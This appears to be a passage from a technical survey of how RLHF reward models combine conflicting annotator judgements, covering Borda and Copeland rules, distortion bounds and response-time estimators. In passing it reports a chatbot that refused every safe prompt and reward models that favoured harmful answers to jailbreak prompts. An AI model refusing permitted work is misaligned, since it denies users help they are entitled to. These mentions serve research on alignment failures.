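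NUTMEG estimates a separate true label for each group and counts an annotator's label as an error only when it differs from their own group's. In simulations, its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for an older method. When a minority made up 30% of the pool, five labels per item were enough to recover its views with 92% accuracy, but when it made up 10%, even 15 labels were too few. On real politeness ratings, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted the groups' votes best. On offensiveness ratings, they did no better than the alternatives, perhaps because people disagreed for reasons unrelated to the demographic groups. NUTMEG would also still treat a person who dissents from their own group as unreliable.

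All these methods work only if someone has saved the individual labels. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that developers publish them, preferably anonymised, with background information about the annotators where they can do so responsibly. They also ask developers to document how they selected annotators. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine reports of 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported how annotators were recruited for 90% of the tasks but described training for only 19%, and they often left out how disagreements were resolved. Studies that used annotators to evaluate models reported less than studies that built datasets.

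## How one score adds up conflicting judgements

A developer who keeps every annotator's label still has to deal with their disagreements. The Bradley–Terry loss settles them by a particular voting rule.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the rule is. They write u(a, z) for the utility of response a, meaning how much the person judging it values it. The z stands for hidden context, which is anything that influences the label but that the reward model doesn't receive. It can include who the annotator is, which criterion they applied, what they assumed about the user and what mood they were in. In any one context the annotator picks the response with the higher utility. The labels pool all the contexts, so the share of comparisons that a wins against b is

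p(a, b) = probability, over all contexts z, that u(a, z) > u(b, z)

where a tie counts as half a win.

Splitting the work adds to the hidden context, z, unless the developer records who judged what and by which criterion, and gives the model that information. Giving the whole job to one person would not eliminate hidden context, since it also includes that person's moods and guesses about the user.

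The Borda count of a response is its average share of wins against all the responses in the pool:

BC(a) = average of p(a, b) over all b

The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the 18th century. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival the voter ranks lower, which produces the same order.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda counts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof. Raise the score r(a) of one response slightly and leave the others alone. The loss then changes at a rate proportional to

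average over b of [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b)]

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the bracket is the predicted share of wins minus the actual share. At the lowest point of the loss this rate must be zero for every response, which means that

BC(a) = average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b))

The best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate exactly. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(b)) over responses b. This function is the same for every response and always increases with t, and BC(a) = f(r(a)). One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

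The proof relies on several simplifying assumptions. It covers one prompt at a time and assumes the developer knows exactly how often each response beats every other, as if from unlimited labels. Both responses in a comparison come from the same fixed pool, and each response can take any score, regardless of how similar responses score. The best-fitting scores must also be finite. They aren't if one response always wins, but a small penalty on large scores fixes that.

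Real training meets these conditions only roughly. Many datasets have two responses per prompt, in which case the Borda count ranks the one with more votes first. The more surprising effects below need at least three alternatives. In two-response datasets they can arise only because the network generalises, for example by treating a short summary of one article much like a short summary of another. The theorem therefore shows the direction in which the loss tends to push scores, but it can't predict the scores of a particular reward model.

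### Small preferences against large ones

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rule with summaries of different lengths. Three groups of equal size value the summaries as follows.

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

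On average, people value short and long summaries more than medium ones. But suppose each person chooses between two summaries with the Bradley–Terry probabilities given by their own utilities. Groups 1 and 3 value medium 1 point more than short, so they pick medium 73% of the time. Group 2 values short 3 points more and picks medium only 5% of the time. Medium gets (73.1 + 4.7 + 73.1)/3 = 50.3% of the votes against short. It gets the same share against long, and short and long tie, so medium has the highest Borda count.

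The formula gives group 2's strong preference less than proportional weight, because a difference three times as large moves the probability of a person's choice less than twice as far from 50%. Two mild preferences can therefore outweigh a strong opposing one.

The margin is very small. Distinguishing 50.3% from 50% with the usual statistical confidence would take about 95,000 comparisons of medium and short, and the fitted scores differ by only 0.013. If the starting model writes all three lengths equally often and the penalty for moving away from it, λ, is 0.1, idealised training raises the share of medium summaries only from 33% to 36%. Training on average utility with the same penalty would have cut it to about 2%. So the practical loss in this example comes mostly from the policy never learning how much two of the groups care about length.

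Even if people's preferences stay the same, the result also depends on how consistently they choose. If they always picked the summary they valued more, medium would win 67% of the votes. If their choices were noisier, so that each difference in utility counted for half as much in the formula, medium would get 47.6% and lose.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with a wider margin, in which people always choose the response they value more. Response X has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the other 40%. Response Y has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and response Z has a utility of 2 for everyone. X has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 for Y and 2 for Z), and 60% of people prefer it to either alternative. But the Borda count ranks Y first, with 0.60 against 0.57 for X, because Y beats Z 90% of the time.

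With only two options, the rule favours the majority's choice, however much the minority has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time, but a poorer student may lose the chance to go to college. In a similar case from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people value one response half a point more than another, while the remaining 10% find it so offensive that they value it 10.5 points less. The offensive response still gets 56% of the votes.

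Other hidden context does no harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the Borda order matches the order of average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent random noise to the utility of every response. Annotators' slips and passing moods often come close to this. The two orders can differ when the context affects some responses more than others. For example, a family's income affects the usefulness of advice about grants more than that of other advice.

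A better loss function could not recover people's average valuation from the same labels. Suppose everyone values response A at 0, while half of people value response B at 3 and the other half at −1. B is better on average. If the two halves instead valued B at 1 and −3, it would be worse on average. But if people always pick the response they value more, they split 50–50 in both cases.

### How the pool of responses changes the winner

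The Borda count is an average over rivals, so the choice of rivals can affect the result. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows this with five people ranking colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. If the only options are red and blue, blue wins three votes to two. With green included, the pairwise votes are as follows.

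| Colour | Votes against red | Votes against green | Votes against blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red now comes first, though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue and nobody likes green best.

The rankings would be the same if green were just a slightly clumsier paraphrase of the red answer, and Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce such near-copies all the time. In the lunch-break example, 70% of annotators prefer the short message to the longer reply. Suppose the developer adds two paraphrases of the longer reply that everybody finds a little worse than the original. The short message still wins 70% of its comparisons, but the original longer reply now wins 30% against the short message and 100% against each paraphrase. That averages 77%, which puts it in first place. Halpern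 and colleagues describe one remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but someone then has to decide which responses count as similar.

Shirali and colleagues found that a small change in the pool of responses can change which one has the highest Borda count. In one of their examples, the top two responses have almost equal counts and swap places when a third response's share of the pool rises from 2% to 4%. They also used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle, with four answers ranging from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The third answer had the highest Borda count, although Republicans, Democrats and everyone else each ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average estimated utility. Changing the mix of answers that each one was compared with, by the equivalent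 of reassigning a fifth of the pool, also changed the Borda winner. The example mainly shows that ordinary opinions can produce these effects, because the researchers estimated the utilities with a model and a survey answer about one's own next car is not much like a chatbot response that everyone receives.

Annotators usually don't choose the pool. A lopsided one was also behind the OpenAI chatbot that refused every safe prompt.

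Voters can also gain by lying under the Borda count. If two of the three people who like blue best claimed to prefer green to red, red's total would fall to 5 and blue would win with 6. Splitting the work probably reduces this problem, because an annotator who sees a single pair doesn't know which other responses are in the pool, or which of them a false answer would help.

### Majority votes before training

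Halpern and colleagues note that taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland. Copeland ranks each response by how many rivals it beats in a majority vote. Under this rule, blue wins the colour example because it beats both red and green, and response X wins because it beats both Y and Z.

Copeland therefore stops the loss from overriding a majority, but it discards even more information about how strongly people feel. In the first example, medium summaries still rank highest because they beat both alternatives. Their 50.3% of the votes now counts as a complete victory, so the thin margin no longer limits the damage.

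This exact switch requires the majority verdict of the whole population. Panels of three or five annotators give intermediate results. Suppose a large population divides over the colours in the same 40–60 proportion as the five people. With panels of three, red wins 35% of its votes against blue and all of its votes against green, an average of 68%. Blue wins 65% against each rival, so red is still first. With panels of five, red's average falls to 66% and blue's rises to 68%, so blue comes first. A developer who pays for two more labels per item could therefore change the winner even though people's preferences stay the same.

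### When everyone agrees and the score does not

Unlike the Borda count, a real reward model can rank response B above response A even when everyone prefers A. This can happen because the model computes all scores from shared parameters, so it can't set each response's score independently. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest such model, in which the score is a weighted sum of a response's features. They prove that fitting it with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, can reverse a unanimous preference.

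A small example along the lines of their proof has two features, detail and warmth. Seven in ten annotators like both equally. The other three dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.002 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.0002 |

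Everybody prefers response 4 to response 3. But the best fit to all the comparisons gives detail a weight of about 0.43 and warmth a weight of about 0.21, so response 4 scores lower than response 3.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the reversal as a trade-off between comparisons. Annotators disagree about most pairs, and each disagreement penalises large score gaps in either direction, which limits the size of the weights. Comparisons between very different responses affect the loss most and largely determine the weights. The two responses in the pair that everyone agrees on are too similar for that pair to have much influence.

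The reversal in the table is far too small for any user to notice. The theorem shows that reversals are possible, but not how often they happen or how much they matter. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give some evidence of how often they happen. (They also report that the original proof has a wrong parameter value, but that the result holds once it is corrected.) They used data from discussion groups of five people who each ranked four AI-written statements. They drew samples of 500 questions and fitted a weighted sum of 768 features with the Bradley–Terry loss. On average, the fitted sum reversed 2.2% of the preferences that all five people shared and 22.7% of those that only a majority held.

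Their own method penalises the model directly for each such reversal and reduced the rates to 0.4% and 1.7%. But they counted reversals on the same comparisons they used for fitting, so the improvement may be smaller on new responses. The features were fixed, whereas a full reward model also adjusts them during training.

Taking a majority vote first doesn't restore the guarantee. Ge and colleagues prove that when the result has to be a weighted sum, any rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote can reverse a unanimous preference. They designed a version of the Copeland voting rule that respects unanimity by checking at each step whether a weighted sum can produce the ranking. It works only if every annotator's own ranking could come from a weighted sum, which is hard to verify.

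Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can fail even with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with limits on their parameters. For weighted sums, unanimity holds if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the responses in each pair are equally far apart, so it depends partly on which pairs the developer collects. They also treat each voter as a principle, such as helpfulness or honesty, because three principles often agree unanimously while a thousand annotators rarely do. A response can then score higher than another despite being worse on every principle.

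More detailed features can also expose cycles in people's preferences. Suppose two thirds of people prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Fitting each preference requires a score gap of ln 2, or 0.69, but no set of scores can put 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a model with crude features may miss such a cycle because it can't distinguish the responses. Richer features remove that error but reveal more cycles that no single score can fit. In the paper's experiments with three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

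### Pooled labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's early dataset to test the effect of one kind of hidden context. Annotators had judged some pairs of responses in the dataset for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers trained small reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, and both together. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. In each pair, one response was safe and the other gave a harmful answer.

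The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52% of the pairs, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness. But the harmlessness model's accuracy at identifying helpful answers to ordinary prompts was 50%, no better than chance. The model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response higher in 25% of the pairs, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 68%, compared with 73% for the helpfulness model. The researchers conclude that one cause of jailbreaks is pooling labels for two criteria without recording which criterion each label was based on.

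According to the appendix, when the researchers used the original labels, the combined model could infer the unrecorded criterion from the prompt, because annotators had mostly judged harmlessness on prompts that invited harm. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The experiment therefore shows what pooling does when the model can't infer the criterion. It also suggests that splitting work by criterion is much safer when each criterion goes with recognisably different prompts.

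### Equally decisive about disputed pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined whether reward models can identify the comparisons that divide annotators. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, then measured the gap between the two responses' scores on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One HelpSteer2 model, trained to predict annotators' majority ratings on a five-point scale, had an average gap of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie. The gap was 1.22 for disputed pairs and 1.34 for pairs on which annotators had strong opposing preferences.

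The researchers describe the gaps for disputed pairs as similar to those for agreed preferences, but this model's gap of 1.22 is about halfway between its gaps for agreed preferences and ties. Still, the gap grew as disputes became more serious, when it should have shrunk.

A second, clearer test is to pick one strongly disputed pair and one other pair at random, and guess that the pair with the smaller score gap is the disputed one. For the models trained in the study, this guess was right only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. For two much larger public reward models, it was right 49% and 40% of the time on MultiPref. Language models acting as judges on MultiPref named a winner about as often for disputed pairs (74%) as for agreed ones (73%).

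Training the Bradley–Terry models on every individual label instead of the majority label made them generally less confident, but no better at identifying the pairs annotators disagreed on. The Borda theorem doesn't explain this, because it implies that an evenly split pair should get a score gap near zero if the developer keeps every vote. The models probably couldn't predict from the text which pairs would divide people. Keeping minority labels instead of taking a majority vote therefore isn't enough if the model can't learn where the minority disagrees.

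### Giving each response a range of scores

Distributional reward models give each response a range of possible scores. The simplest version produces an average score μ and a spread s for each response, and computes the probability that a beats b as

P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, a wins 92% of the time. If both spreads are 2, it wins 64%. Another version gives a probability for each of several fixed score levels. The spread is meant to represent differences between people or criteria, so it should remain however many labels the developer collects.

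Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on the pooled labels. They also tried using them cautiously, judging each response by the score at the bottom 1% of its range.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of label | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, using the average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, used cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
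| Score levels, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, used cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using only the average scores made the models more vulnerable than an ordinary one. A helpful answer to a dangerous request scores well by one criterion and badly by the other, so its range of scores is wide and the low end is poor. Judging responses cautiously, by that low end, gave better results. The best version preferred the harmful response in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the single score. The mixture of criteria was also detectable in the data as a whole. The response itself could explain 0.89 of the variation in utility for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but 0.53 when the two were pooled.

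Zhang and colleagues improved the training by also using ties and the strength of each preference. Their version with an average and a spread recognised the disputed pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted which response annotators preferred as accurately as an ordinary model. A version with five score levels recognised the disputed pair 65% of the time on HelpSteer2. The original training method did worse in their tests, predicting preferences with only 53% and 57% accuracy, when chance would give 50%.

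Recognition rates of 58% to 65% are too low to decide automatically which labels to trust, but they can help people choose what to inspect. When the researchers checked the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark for chatbots, they found 21 where some chatbots refused and others complied, and 8 that were ambiguous.

Caution also has a drawback where disagreement is a matter of taste. In the summary example, short and long summaries are each worth nothing to two of the three groups, while medium ones are worth 1 to everyone, so a cautious developer would choose medium by a wide margin. Caution may be sensible for dangerous chemistry, but here it gives people who care about summary length even less of what they want.

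### The case for Borda

Many voting theorists would not call the medium summary a mistake. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda favours responses acceptable to many people over ones with intense but narrow support. A chatbot that must give everyone the same answer might do well to choose one that nobody hates. Borda also limits the influence of extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who mostly criticise the rule, warn that catering to people with the most extreme views could be quite dangerous.

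Average utility is not obviously a better standard either. A short summary satisfies group 2 and leaves the other two with nothing. Anyone who cares most about the worst-off group would choose the medium summary. So would anyone who multiplies the utilities instead of adding them, which is a common way to favour balanced outcomes.

Shirali and colleagues have a reply to this last argument. The zero on each person's scale is as arbitrary as the zero of a reward model's scores, and moving it could change which group counts as worst off, or which product is largest. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average gives the same ranking wherever the zeros are. This is a good reason to want the average, though it can't be recovered from the same anonymous labels.

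Borda also protects against divisive answers less reliably than its defenders suggest. It counts how often people prefer a response, so strong objections from a few people make little difference, which is how the offensive response could win. It can make a model dull, too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that models may feel like "the safe average" partly because of the loss, even without deliberate safety training. That is plausible, but other parts of training could also make models bland.

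Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a model can learn p(a, b), the share of people who would prefer response a to response b, so the developer can choose a voting rule later instead of accepting the one built into the loss. From those shares, the developer can calculate the Borda or Copeland ranking without collecting new labels, and see which responses rank differently. Rules that need each person's complete ranking still can't be used, because the shares don't show which votes came from the same person.

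## What is lost when each person gives only a few labels

Even exact counts of how many people prefer each response to every other one don't show which votes came from the same person. If each annotator judges only one pair and nobody records who they were, collecting more labels of the same kind can't supply this information.

### Two populations with the same labels

Take the lunch-break responses again, where A is the short message and B is the longer reply that mentions legal rights. In a divided population, 70% of people value A 2 units more than B. The other 30%, perhaps people whose managers break the law, value B 6 units more than A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people in the larger group pick A 88.1% of the time and people in the smaller group 0.2% of the time, so A's share of the votes is

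0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.002 = 61.7%

The average difference in utility is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4, so B is better on average. In a population where everybody values A about 0.48 units more than B, people also pick A 61.7% of the time, but A is better for them.

With one anonymous label per person, the two populations produce the same data, and a reward model scores A 0.48 higher in both cases. With a million labels, the developer could estimate A's share to within a tenth of a percentage point but still couldn't tell which population the labels came from.

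Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. If there are at least two responses and two types of user, no method can learn which response has the higher average utility without some information about the annotators. This holds for any continuous formula that turns utilities into choices. The problem arises because equal increases in preference don't have equal effects on the chance of picking a response. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the first unit of preference raises that chance from 50% to 73%, while the sixth raises it only from 99.3% to 99.8%. Votes therefore barely distinguish a strong preference from an extremely strong one. Halpern and colleagues point out that the problem would disappear if every unit raised the chance by the same amount, because the vote share would then track average utility.

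*The Sign Estimator*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the standard way of pooling these votes gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes a simple alternative. But any method that uses only anonymous choices must give the same answer for the divided population and the united one, so it must be wrong about one of them. Which one depends on what the method assumes about how preferences are distributed.

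A more basic objection to the example is that, in this model, "6 units" means only that a person almost never picks the other response. Someone who reads carefully and rarely makes mistakes will seem to care more than someone with the same feelings who is often distracted. Adding up utilities across people assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, and the earlier evidence on inconsistent annotators makes that doubtful. The objection doesn't justify using the vote share, but it means that even a developer who knew how consistently each person chose would need a further assumption to say who had more at stake.

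### How much average utility can be lost

The impossibility result leaves open how large the damage is. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures it with a distortion ratio, which is the worst-case value of the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a ratio of 2 means that in the worst case people get half the average utility they could have had.

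They put every person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and write the chance of choosing x over y as σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. The number β sets how decisively people choose. If each person gives one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a ratio below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited people.

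An example along the lines of their proof shows where the loss comes from. Suppose β is 5 and the developer has 100 candidate replies, one of which mentions a legal right. Just under 20% of people value that reply at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values it at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's mild one cancel out, so every pair of replies splits the votes 50–50. The reply about the legal right has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but the developer can't tell from the votes which reply is best and has to guess.

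| β | Chance of picking a perfect response over a worthless one | Lowest ratio any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF with no penalty for moving away from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

Without that penalty, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda count. Its true worst case is between the values in the last two columns. For large β, it is at least about β, which is twice the best possible guarantee.

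A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee exactly. The goal is a chatbot whose answers a randomly chosen person would prefer at least half the time over those of any rival answering the same question. If one response beats all the others in majority votes, the chatbot always gives that response. If the majorities form a cycle, as in the earlier example with three responses, it gives each response a third of the time. In practice, developers approximate this by training a model against versions of itself, without reducing people's choices to one score per response.

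Nash learning still can't recover information that the labels don't contain. With only the two lunch-break responses to choose from, it would always give A, whether the population was united or divided. The loss in the divided population is modest. If each person's less preferred response has a utility of 0 and β is 6, the average utility is 0.23 for A and 0.30 for B. The ratio is 1.3, compared with a worst case of about 3 for that β.

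RLHF can do much worse once training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose people compare a detailed plan, a short tip and a joke. With β at 5, 97% of them value the plan at 1, the tip at 0.2 and the joke at 0. The other 3% value the joke at 1 and the rest at 0. Nearly all the comparisons in the training data involve plans, perhaps because a stronger model wrote many of the responses, but the model in training can hardly ever write one. Against the plan, the joke wins 3.6% of the votes and the tip 3.2%, so the joke gets the higher score. The penalty keeps plans rare, so the model learns to tell jokes, which have an average utility of 0.03, instead of giving tips, which have 0.19. In a direct vote, 71% of people would choose the tip over the joke. Nash learning uses that direct vote and avoids the mistake. With β at 10, a similar example works with a minority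 of one person in 5,000, and the chosen response has 500 times less average utility than the better one. Gölz and colleagues prove that the ratio between the best achievable average utility and what RLHF achieves can grow exponentially with β.

This exponential result depends on training data that differ greatly from what the model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the starting model, which is closer to what many developers try to arrange. In a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse the data mismatch and the effect of clipping, which limits how extreme a reward can get. They call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their title. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

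All these ratios describe constructed worst cases, and they also depend on where zero falls on each person's scale. If the 70% in the divided population valued both lunch-break responses 0.5 higher, A would still be the wrong choice by the same margin, but the ratio would fall from 1.3 to 1.1. The more robust finding is that a loss remains however many people the developer asks.

### A second label from the same person

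A 50–50 split can mean that nobody cares, or that half of the people firmly want A and half firmly want B. Saravanan and colleagues showed that asking the same people again can tell these cases apart. The second question can be different from the first. Suppose short and long answers each get half the votes on a question about lunch breaks and on another about coffee. If everyone is indifferent, people will choose the short answer both times in 25% of cases, compared with 50% if half of the people always prefer short answers.

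The average difference in utility is zero in both cases, but it still matters which case it is. Halpern and colleagues give an example with one response worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. A developer who wants to avoid leaving anyone badly off should prefer the first response, but can't identify it from single labels.

Two groups of researchers have proved that a little more information per person can be enough, under conditions that Halpern and colleagues summarise. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's known features and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. Under these assumptions, one two-way comparison per person can't reveal how people's weights differ, but richer feedback,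 such as comparing three responses, can. They also use a procedure that alternates between guessing each annotator's type and training a separate policy for each type. Shirali and colleagues object that this procedure is complicated and has no guarantees.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, also use weighted sums but assume that people always pick the response they value more. Two comparisons per person then identify the whole distribution of preferences, including how many people hold each combination of weights. Even one comparison per person is enough to find the average weights. This doesn't contradict Shirali and colleagues, because the model gives everyone's list of weights the same length, so nobody can care more than anyone else. With a single feature, each person's weight is +1 or −1, and the average follows from the vote share. The divided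 population breaks this assumption because its minority cares three times as much as its majority.

Two answers about the same pair also don't settle the matter without an assumption of this kind. The table adds a third population to the two described above.

| Population | Response with higher average utility | A's share of votes | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% prefer A by 2, 30% prefer B by 6 | B, by 0.40 | 61.7% | 85% |
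| Everyone prefers A by 0.48 | A, by 0.48 | 61.7% | 53% |
| 60% prefer A by 2.86, 40% prefer B by 1.95 | A, by 0.94 | 61.7% | 85% |

A second label rules out the united population, but the other two still look identical, even though they call for different responses. The proofs get around this by combining answers about many pairs whose features overlap. Their conclusions therefore depend on the assumption that a few fixed features explain people's choices, and nobody knows the right features for a real language model.

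Shirali and colleagues take a more modest approach and use paired labels to correct ordinary training. They start from the approximation

P(A over B) ≈ σ(Δ) + ½ σ″(Δ) × V

where Δ is the average difference in utility, V is how much that difference varies between people, and σ″ measures how sharply the curve bends. Standard training leaves out the last term. No estimator of the usual kind, which minimises an average loss over the data, can learn V from anonymous labels. To estimate it, the developer trains a model on pairs of labels that came from the same person, possibly about different prompts. The model predicts J, the probability that one person would choose A on two occasions. Then

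V ≈ (J − A's share²) / σ′(Δ)²

where σ′ is the slope of the curve. In the united population, J is 0.38, exactly the square of A's share, so V is 0 and the correction vanishes. In the divided population J is 0.54, which reveals that people differ.

Because the correction uses only A's share and J, it can't distinguish the two populations in the table that give the same answer twice 85% of the time. It works best when people's preferences don't differ too much. The researchers tested it in a small simulation with three equal-sized groups, not on a language model. Ordinary training favoured a compromise, whereas corrected training favoured the responses with the highest average utility. Making the correction stronger than the theory recommends helped further.

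The researchers invented three types of user, who liked long, short and medium-length texts. They then fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on much richer data, in which every type labels every pair of texts. When all types agree, the odds that they prefer A to B depend only on the sum of their preferences, so a developer can learn the average by training only on unanimous cases. This raised the reward model's agreement with the true average to 93.9%, from 89.6% with ordinary training on anonymous labels. For a directly trained policy, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

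This wastes a lot of data. Suppose ten types of user split like the divided population, with seven preferring A by 2 and three preferring B by 6. They would agree on B about 55 times as often as on A, which is correct, but they would agree on either only once in about 2.9 million panels. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly must discard every case of disagreement to reliably find the best average. They suggest training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the labels but takes more computation.

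Linking labels to people also raises the political question of whether a minority's stronger preferences should override a majority's. Gölz and colleagues show that collecting more comparisons per person doesn't improve the guarantee for any method that avoids responses that lose every majority vote. To do better, a developer must sometimes choose such a response because the minority who prefer it appear to care more. Many people would accept that for the legal-rights reply but might not for a chatbot's position on abortion.

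### Response times as a measure of strength

If a developer can't or won't link labels, the time each answer takes may reveal how strongly people feel. People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) builds on the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological account of this pattern. The model treats a decision as a needle that jitters at random while drifting towards the response the person values more. The person answers when the needle reaches a threshold b on either side. A strong preference makes the needle drift faster, so it arrives sooner. If we ignore the times, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

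In the divided population, votes for A would take about 1.8 times as long on average as votes for B, because most votes for B come from people who feel strongly. In the united population both kinds of vote would take equally long. The estimator exploits this difference by averaging

z × w(t)

over all the labels, where z is +1 for a vote for A and −1 for a vote for B, and the weight w(t) is larger for quicker answers. With b at 1, an answer after 0.2 units of time gets a weight of 4, one after 0.5 gets 1, and one after 1 gets about 0.16. Echenique and colleagues prove that this average equals the average difference in utility, whatever the mix of people. They can also estimate b from the response times, mainly the quickest. As the number of people grows, the method finds the right average even if each person gives a single anonymous label. In their linear model, it brings the distortion ratio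 down to 1.

The evidence from real people is encouraging, but it comes from choices about rewards rather than chatbots. The researchers used 13,793 choices by 98 participants between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. They treated the average of the participants' individually estimated preferences as the truth and tried to recover it from anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, the method's estimate was about 3.6 degrees from the truth, compared with about 6.5 degrees for the Bradley–Terry model, so response times improved an estimate that was already good. Nobody has repeated the test on judgements of language models, because standard preference datasets don't include response times.

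The method could easily fail in commercial annotation. An annotator comparing two long responses spends most of the time reading them, and reading time does not indicate preference. If reading adds the same amount of time for everyone, the basic estimate of b breaks down completely, but the researchers give a corrected version. They leave the more realistic case, in which reading time varies from person to person, for future work. For longer texts, they suggest treating length as another feature of the response.

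The effect of hurry is harder to correct because the method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, while a five-minute timer or piece-rate pay may lead some annotators to settle for less certainty. The researchers show that when thresholds differ, their estimate of b moves towards the least cautious person's value. If that halves the estimate from 1 to 0.5, the weight of an answer given after 0.5 units of time falls from 1 to less than 0.01, and careful annotators barely affect the average. Developers can reduce this distortion by estimating b separately for each type of task or interface, as Echenique and colleagues recommend, but this doesn't help if annotators on the same task differ in caution.

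When quick answers carry more weight, hurried annotators who always pick the longer response do more harm than in an ordinary vote, because each quick click may count as several careful judgements. An annotator who is interrupted during a task appears almost indifferent, so people who work while looking after children could lose influence without anyone noticing. And if annotators learned how the weighting works, they could gain influence by clicking faster.

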